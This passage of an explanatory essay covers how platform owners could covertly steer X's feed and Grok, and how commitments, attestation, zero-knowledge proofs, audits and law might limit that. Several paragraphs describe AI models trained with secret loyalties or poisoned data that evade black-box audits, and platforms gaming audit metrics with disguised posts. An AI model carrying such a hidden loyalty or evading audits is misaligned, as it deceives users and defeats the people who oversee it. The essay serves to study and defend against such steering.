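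However, they cannot run the one X uses. Clayton Bax, who writes as Onyx Digital Intelligence, read the code the next day. Bax's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) reports that X supplied a small demonstration model of about three gigabytes and that, according to X's notes, the live system uses a larger one. X also withheld the written instructions for the language models that judge posts. According to a comment in the code, publishing them would make the system easier to game.

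Platforms have reason to withhold the instructions they give a language model, since spammers would read them too. But those instructions are the easiest place to hide a preference. An owner who told the model to treat complaints about a new airport's noise as low quality could publish all of the remaining code without revealing that instruction.

### What readers found in the August code

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026) describes a gap between X's rules and the tool X released with them. The tool shows users any labels on their accounts and posts that might limit their reach. When X's system decides that a reply is spam, it normally sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label. For accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international bodies, the code skips the label but still records the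 zero, so the tool would probably show those users nothing.

Bax is careful not to overstate this. One of the two spam checks usually skips such accounts, so the gap mainly affects replies in threads where a participant has more than 15,000 followers. Only X knows how often this happens. There is no sign of a political purpose, and the exemption may simply protect well-known accounts from mistaken labels. The code also lets X limit a label to particular countries or viewers, but it does not show whether X uses those options. An owner could use them to hide posts in one country before an election.

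Bax tied his findings to one dated version of the code so that others can check them, but the code has changed many times since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who reads every release with the help of an AI model, describes a release from around the start of December that changed 211 files. In that release, X began looking up labels on posts that fish for replies, so that the system could ignore their predicted replies when ranking them. The public code did not include the final switch for this rule, but Mick guessed that the switch was on.

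The reaction weights have changed too. According to Mick, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. A like, which counted for 0.5 in JOPR's reading of the August code, now counts for 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 likes to about 79. The order of posts depends on how the weights compare with one another, so the higher penalty alone doesn't show that X became stricter.

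### Grok's published prompts

A system prompt is much easier to read than ranking code, and xAI has published Grok's since the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. Researchers can also test how a prompt affects the model's answers, as the New York Times did with Grok prompts from different dates.

But the published file can leave out a lot. For 16 hours in July 2025, discarded instructions were back in use, and a user who checked the current prompt on GitHub would not have known which instructions Grok was following. Users also couldn't tell from the file why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions. In 2026, Convovo's researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests.

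To check a published prompt or ranking rule directly, an outsider would need the live model, its current settings and the same data about the user. Test accounts offer a partial check. If the published code halves the score of a certain kind of post but test accounts show no drop in its reach, the platform probably isn't running that code. A match would prove little, since many different systems could produce similar feeds.

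Publishing a false copy would still be risky for the company, because any engineer with access to both versions could compare them, and a regulator could ask about the difference.

### Commitments, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers stronger evidence than the company's word. The simplest tool is a commitment, which fixes a file's contents without revealing them. The company puts its model, prompts, multipliers and other settings into one file, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the file through a hash function. The function turns the file into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing one multiplier from 1 to 1.5 produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

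A company can publish a dated hash, or fingerprint, of the file that holds its platform's settings. If a regulator later demands the settings for that day, it can hash the file it receives and check that the result matches the published fingerprint. This prevents the company from inventing a clean file after an investigation begins. If each fingerprint is computed partly from the previous one, the company also can't quietly drop a version from the series. But it could still publish the fingerprint of an honest file and run a different one.

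Hardware attestation is designed to show whether a platform is running the program it committed to. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program loaded there and signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. An auditor, or the user's own app, checks the signature and compares the hash with the published fingerprint. If both checks pass, the computer that sent the feed was running the committed program.

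Attestation takes little enough computation to use on every request, but it depends on the chip being secure. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into these protected areas, and a platform's owner has an advantage over most attackers because the computers are in the company's own buildings. Attestation also covers only the program inside the protected area. If another computer has already removed every post against the airport, the attested program will correctly rank the remaining posts, and attestation will not reveal the removal.

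A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip. It lets the company prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing everything that went into it. For a feed, the method works as follows:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of its model and settings.
2. It ranks a user's feed and records the score of each post.
3. It translates the ranking calculation into a very long list of equations, which hold only if each step was done correctly with the committed numbers.
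4. It produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the fingerprint.
5. The user's app or an auditor checks the proof against the fingerprint, the post and the score, without seeing the model.

In the earlier airport example, the argument for the airport scored 0.188 without a boost and 0.282 with one. If the company had committed to a multiplier of 1, it could not produce a valid proof for the score of 0.282.

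In 2023 Daniel Kang and colleagues adapted a proof system to the main ranking model in Twitter's newly published code, so the idea is more than theoretical. Checking a proof is quick, but producing one often takes thousands of times as much computing as running the model, and the amount grows with the size of the model. X now uses a much more complex system than it did in 2023.

A company would therefore have to prove a sample of its scores. The platform in the earlier example has 10 billion views a day, so it produces at least that many scores. Assuming for illustration that one proof takes a server one second, proving them all would keep about 116,000 servers busy around the clock. Proving a random sample of one in 10,000 would need 12 servers, or about 700 if each proof took a minute.

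Checking a random sample of scores is enough to catch most cheating. If an owner altered 1 percent of the scores, the chance that 500 random checks would all miss it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7 percent. If the owner altered only one score in a thousand, an auditor would need about 5,000 checks to be equally likely to catch it. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of volunteers that an audit of donated feeds could need to find a targeted tilt, because a proof tests each score exactly and does not have to separate a small change from ordinary variation. But the company must record its scores before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, or it could cheat on all the others.

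| Method | What it can show | What it depends on | What an owner could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | What the company says its rules are | The company's honesty | Run different code or settings |
| Commitment | That a file existed on a given date and has not changed | The hash function | Run a different file |
| Hardware attestation | That a computer was running the committed program | The chip and its maker | Alter what goes into the program or what happens to its results |
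| Zero-knowledge proof | That a score came from the committed model and settings | The mathematics and a correct translation into equations | Commit to a biased model, or choose biased inputs |

### A biased model that runs exactly as committed

A fingerprint doesn't reveal what is in the file. An owner could publish the fingerprint of settings that boost an account by a multiplier of 1.5, then truthfully prove that every feed came from those settings. To rule this out, somebody has to examine the file, or the company has to prove something about its contents. For example, it could prove that the settings contain no multiplier for any individual account, without publishing them.

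Such a proof can't show whether a trained model is fair. If the company trained its ranking model on data that left out one party's most popular posts, the model would be biased, but no number in it would represent that decision. The proof would still confirm that the model computed each score correctly. The proof also doesn't check the model's inputs, including the pool of candidate posts and the labels that a language model has attached to them.

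Even so, proofs would make an owner's steering harder to change and to deny. An owner who wanted a boost for seven weeks before an election would have to commit to a new version when the boost began and another when it ended. A regulator could see both dates and ask for both versions.

### When an audit score becomes a target

Regulators could also measure what the platform shows people instead of inspecting its model. But once a company knows how the regulator will calculate its score, it can improve the score without improving the feed. Burnat and Davidson (2026) analyse this problem in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, which looks at audits of harmful recommendations, such as those shown to children.

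In Burnat and Davidson's model, a program scores every post from 0 to 1 for how harmful it appears. The auditor averages the scores of the posts the platform recommends and passes the platform if the average is no higher than a fixed budget, here 0.20. But the same material can appear in several versions, with different captions, thumbnails or wording, and the program may detect some and miss others. Burnat and Davidson illustrate the result with a small invented catalogue that includes three harmful posts, each with a disguised version that is just as harmful.

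| Post | Score of the obvious version | Score of the disguised version | Score of both after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful post 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Harmful post 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Harmful post 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Four harmless posts | 0.05 to 0.14 | None | Unchanged |

A platform that recommended only the disguised version of post 1 would average 0.15 and pass the audit, even though everything it recommended was harmful.

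Burnat and Davidson's repair is to group equivalent versions and give every version the worst score in its group, so that swapping one for another no longer helps. The lowest score that any harmful post can now have is 0.85, which they call the coverage. If H is the share of recommendations that are harmful, those posts alone add at least 0.85 × H to the average. The average may not exceed 0.20, so:

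0.85 × H ≤ 0.20, and therefore H ≤ 0.20 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.235

At most 23.5 percent of recommendations can be harmful, however the platform chooses its posts. Without the repair, the lowest harmful score is 0.10, and the same calculation gives a cap of 200 percent, which is no limit.

The actual share would be lower, because harmless posts use up some of the budget too. Burnat and Davidson calculated that a platform seeking only to maximise its own benefit, such as viewing time, would fill 92.6 percent of the feed with the harmless post that scores 0.14 and the rest with post 1, which brings the average to exactly 0.20. Harmful posts would make up 7.4 percent of the feed, and the platform's benefit would fall by 18 percent compared with gaming the unrepaired score. Giving each group its average score would also stop the swapping, but it would let the harmful share rise to 14.6 percent, because the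 disguised versions would lower the scores of the obvious ones.

The cap depends on good groups and good labels. If the program scores every version of some harmful post at 0.05 or less, the coverage drops to 0.05 and the cap becomes useless. Mistaken labels raise the cap by the largest share of recommendations that could be mislabelled. A platform can concentrate its recommendations on mislabelled posts, so the average error rate is not a safe estimate of that share. The repair also doesn't cover new disguises that the auditor has not grouped, or a platform that lobbies for looser groups. Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on invented catalogues and on one built partly from a public set of hate-speech examples, but not on a working platform.

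An audit of political balance would have a similar weakness. An owner who knew which words the auditor's program used to recognise political posts could promote posts that made the same argument in other words. Grouping equivalent posts would help, but the auditor would have to decide which political arguments are equivalent, and each side would have reason to dispute the decision.

### Questioning a model and looking inside it

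An AI assistant has no fixed catalogue of posts to score, so auditors have to examine the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne describe three kinds of evidence they can use. Auditors can question the model from outside and look for suspicious answers. If they have access to its weights, they can search its internal workings for harmful patterns. They can also audit the training data by filtering for poisoned text and checking records of where each part came from.

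Questioning a model from outside needs the least cooperation from the company, and it can reveal a broad slant like the one Convovo found in Grok's election picks. But in the tests in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), this method mostly missed secret loyalties, while checks of the training data did better.

Access to the weights lets auditors test the model without the company's system prompt and filters, and compare it with earlier versions. But the tools for finding a hidden aim in billions of weights are immature. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the defences they describe seriously underdeveloped.

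Training data is the hardest evidence to get from an owner under suspicion. A company has every reason to find and remove text that an outsider has poisoned, but an owner who ordered the tampering could give auditors a copy with the incriminating examples taken out. If the company had published a fingerprint of the data before training began, auditors could detect the removal, but they still couldn't tell whether the company had used only that data. To check that, they would have to rerun at least part of the training and see whether they got the same model, which takes computing power and access that few outside the largest AI companies have.

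## Who may limit an owner's steering, and by what means?

An auditor who proved that an owner had biased a feed or a chatbot would still need a rule against it. In the United States, the owner has a strong argument that the government may not make such a rule.

### The newspaper argument

A newspaper's editor decides which letters to print and what goes on the front page, and the government cannot order the editor to choose differently. The trade association CCIA's *On Algorithms, Expression, and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that the Constitution likewise protects companies that use algorithms to edit and curate feeds.

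The leading decision is the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop what their politicians saw as platforms' bias against conservatives. Texas barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they apply their own standards to choose, order and label posts in their main feeds, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views.

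The majority relied on a 1974 case about a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. The judges in that case had some sympathy with the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate opinion, but they struck down the law. A state therefore could not make an owner give rival candidates equal reach. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote that if people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to do it, the First Amendment protects their choice. She did not discuss whether they would have to tell users about it.

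The US Supreme Court left open the status of feeds that respond "solely to how users act online" and don't apply any standards of the company's own. Justice Barrett also wondered about an owner who asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets it decide which posts are hateful, and about companies whose foreign executives set the policy.

Two trial courts have since leaned in different directions. In June 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the First Amendment applies when people and algorithms shape a feed together, though a platform that mainly shows whatever keeps users engaged might have to accept more regulation. The case is going to trial. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) let California enforce a law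 that stops platforms from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. TikTok, Meta and Google had argued that their feeds convey the message "we think you will like this". The judge replied that such a feed reflects the user's own interests, not the company's views. Law professors have urged the appeals court to protect algorithmic recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026).

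The California judge treated a company's rules against hate speech as protected value judgments. By his reasoning, an owner who boosts posts in favour of a new airport is also making a value judgment, so the boost may, oddly, have a better claim to protection than the engagement ranking it distorts.

Owners who claim a feed as their own speech may lose some protection from lawsuits. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, describes appeals judges who reason that Section 230 does not cover a curated feed if the feed is the company's speech under *Moody*. He objects that a right to arrange other people's posts does not turn each post into the platform's own. Meta asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to rule on both the Section 230 protection and the constitutional one.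 Even if the judges Calvert criticises prevail, a voter who saw too many posts about an airport would have no obvious injury to sue over.

### What secrecy, scale and lack of alternatives add

Unlike newspaper readers, users of a feed do not know that somebody chose what they see, and they do not all see the same thing, so a critic has no shared front page to hold up as evidence. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, in order to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to a person's judgment, and coercion takes away acceptable options. Manipulation need not involve any falsehood. On their account, it harms autonomy because people can no longer recognise their decisions as their own, and they argue that politics needs stronger protection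 against this than shopping does.

A covert boost is hidden and serves the owner's ends, but it is less clear whether it exploits a weakness. People may take a post's prominence as a sign that others care about it, and a boost abuses that habit. But a boost may also show someone a sound argument, which they then weigh properly.

Critics argue that manipulation need not be hidden. A relative who lays on guilt may be manipulating someone who sees the tactic clearly. One rival account defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer does not care whether the method helps people reason well. On that view, a notice at the top of a tilted feed would not be enough to excuse it, and a feed that provokes quarrels to hold attention could be manipulative even if nobody favoured a party. The hidden-influence account better explains why Google's signed message to Brazilians seems less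 troubling than the secret multiplier on Elon Musk's tweets, but the careless-influence account better explains what is wrong with a disclosure that nobody will read.

The moral case for limiting an owner's steering is stronger for a large platform than for a newspaper, because a platform can show each user a different feed and leaving it can mean losing touch with friends. Neither point would allow an American government to rebalance the opinions in a feed, because the Supreme Court has rejected that aim even for speakers with unusual power. The Court has left room for competition law. In 1997 it upheld rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, because the purpose was to keep those stations on the air and not to change the mix of opinions.

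### Would a duty to disclose survive?

A duty to disclose would let owners steer their platforms but not hide that they do so. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government may require factual information in commercial advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not unduly burden speech. The federal appeals court for Florida applied that test to the state's disclosure rules in 2022, and the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida lists the results. The Supreme Court later set the appeals court's ruling aside, but it is still a useful guide to which disclosure rules judges might allow.

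| Florida's rule | Appeals court's view in 2022 | Comparable limit on an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Publish moderation standards | Probably constitutional | A public list of boosts and demotions |
| Tell users about rule changes | Probably constitutional | A public log of ranking changes |
| Let users see view counts | Probably constitutional | Data for outside auditors |
| Explain each moderation decision | Probably unconstitutional | A reason for every demoted post |
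| Let users opt out of ranking | Probably unconstitutional | A compulsory unranked feed |
| Change rules at most every 30 days | Probably unconstitutional | A freeze before elections |

The judges accepted duties to state general facts but thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would burden companies and discourage them from moderating. A duty to list every multiplier attached to a named account or viewpoint would be closer to the rules they accepted. It should cover numerical facts, such as "this account's posts score 1.5 times as much", because a company could refuse to adopt a characterisation such as "this feed favours the right", as X did when California wanted reports on hate speech. Even a narrow duty could be struck down, since a feed is not an advertisement and Justice Clarence Thomas wants the court to reconsider *Zauderer*.

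A dishonest owner would leave the boost off the list. But a regulator could prove that the list was false more easily than it could prove a motive, and the law protects deceptive commercial claims far less than editorial choices. In Europe, where platforms must already describe their main ranking parameters, the free-speech objection is weaker, but a dishonest owner could still leave out a boost.

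### Controls inside the company

Companies could make steering harder without any finding of wrongdoing, for example by requiring several people to approve each change to ranking or prompts. This slows engineers down, particularly when they are fighting spam. It works against a rogue employee but does little against an owner who can dismiss the approvers. In May 2025 xAI promised stricter review of Grok's prompts, but the changes made that July came from the company itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls and programmes to catch insider threats, but doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to fund them.

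An approver can bind a platform's owner only if the owner cannot remove them. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts paid through a trust, comes closest to this. It can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it can only advise on policy and has no authority over ranking weights.

Tamper-evident logs are a less demanding limit. If an outsider holds a fingerprint of every ranking or prompt change, the owner can still order a boost but cannot erase the record without detection. Web security already relies on a similar system. Firms that issue the certificates used to verify websites' identities record them in public logs, because major browsers reject unlogged certificates. No outsider has comparable power over a feed, except perhaps a regulator that could fine the company for a gap in the log.

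A freeze on ranking changes before an election would stop a last-minute boost. In 2020, 2022 and 2024, Meta refused new political advertisements in the final week before US elections, but that rule applied to advertisers, not to Meta's own engineers. A ranking freeze would have blocked many of Facebook's emergency measures in 2020, and it would lock in any existing bias. It would need exceptions for emergencies, which the owner would declare.

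### Protection for employees who speak

Employees exposed most of the known changes to feeds, so protecting them is a small burden compared with what it could reveal. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive bans retaliation against workers who report breaches of EU law, and requires employers who punish them to prove they had another reason. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. The directive predates the Digital Services Act and doesn't mention it, though its broad wording on consumer protection and the internal market may cover many breaches. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An engineer employed in Texas could rarely rely on these protections.

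Whether American law protects whistleblowers depends on what they report. Federal law protects employees who report securities fraud, which is why Frances Haugen's complaint to the financial regulator alleged that Facebook had misled investors. California protects workers who report suspected breaches of any law, and since January 2026 it has also protected certain AI company staff who report catastrophic risks. But boosting a party's lawful posts breaks no general American law, so an engineer who reported it would often have no violation to cite. One who went to a journalist would have even less protection. A duty to disclose such boosts would also help, because employees could then report an undisclosed one as a violation.

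### What AI developers promise

Some AI developers have published rules that limit how far their models may favor the company. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them not to pursue their own agenda or treat the company's revenue as a goal, and rules out using them for large-scale manipulation. Anthropic's constitution, which it uses to train Claude, asks Claude to weigh harms its conduct could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. It also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

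A model trained to follow a company's published document might refuse an executive's self-serving instruction. This is a real obstacle that a ranking formula, which cannot refuse instructions, does not present. But the company writes the document, can rewrite it, and controls the training that gives it effect. Someone with that control could train a secret loyalty into a model without changing the published text.

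Outsiders have few ways to enforce such promises. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company takes more risk by making a specific promise, such as publishing every system prompt, than by using a slogan such as "maximally truth-seeking". The US government can also use its purchasing power, and in July 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order puts commercial pressure on developers, but it lets the administration in office judge what counts as neutral.

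### Feeds that users or third parties control

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone likes. California's law lets parents choose such a feed for their children. An owner could no longer target undecided voters in such a feed, but could still boost the same posts for everyone. A chronological feed of followed accounts leaves less room for steering.

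Letting users choose a chronological feed limits an owner's steering only if people use it. About a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using the chronological feed. Facebook and Instagram users whom researchers moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent noticeably less time on the platforms, which gives companies funded by advertising a reason to make the option hard to keep. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back.

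Middleware would go further by letting independent firms rank or label a platform's posts for users who choose them, as Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2020. A newspaper, a church or a university could run a feed, and the owner's multiplier would no longer decide the order of posts in it. Bluesky already works much like this. Anyone can build a feed there for others to subscribe to, which let researchers test less hostile rankings on the network. But Bluesky is much smaller than X, and the company still runs the default feed.

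On other platforms, middleware limits the owner only as long as the owner permits it. Twitter cut off independent apps in January 2023, soon after Musk bought the company. A law could require access, but American courts might treat that as interference with editing, as the appeals court treated Florida's opt-out rule. Middleware also costs money that users may not want to pay, gives another company a record of what they read, and lets that company steer them too.

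### Rules on ownership

Ownership rules limit owners most directly because they determine who may own a platform. The United States has long limited foreign control of broadcasters. It used the same idea to force the sale of TikTok's American service, and *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* allowed it to do so. Barrett's doubts about foreign executives suggest that such rules are easier to defend constitutionally than rules about content. They are also the most drastic option. One drawback, seen in the TikTok sale, is that the new owners depend on the goodwill of the president who approved the deal.

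No comparable American rule limits a citizen who buys a social network to promote their own views. Competition law can block a merger or break up a monopoly because of market power, but not because of the owner's politics. The EU's Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, goes somewhat further. It requires national authorities to assess how media mergers, including some that involve online platforms, would affect the range of opinions available. The assessment applies only when a company changes hands, so it does not affect an owner who is already in control.
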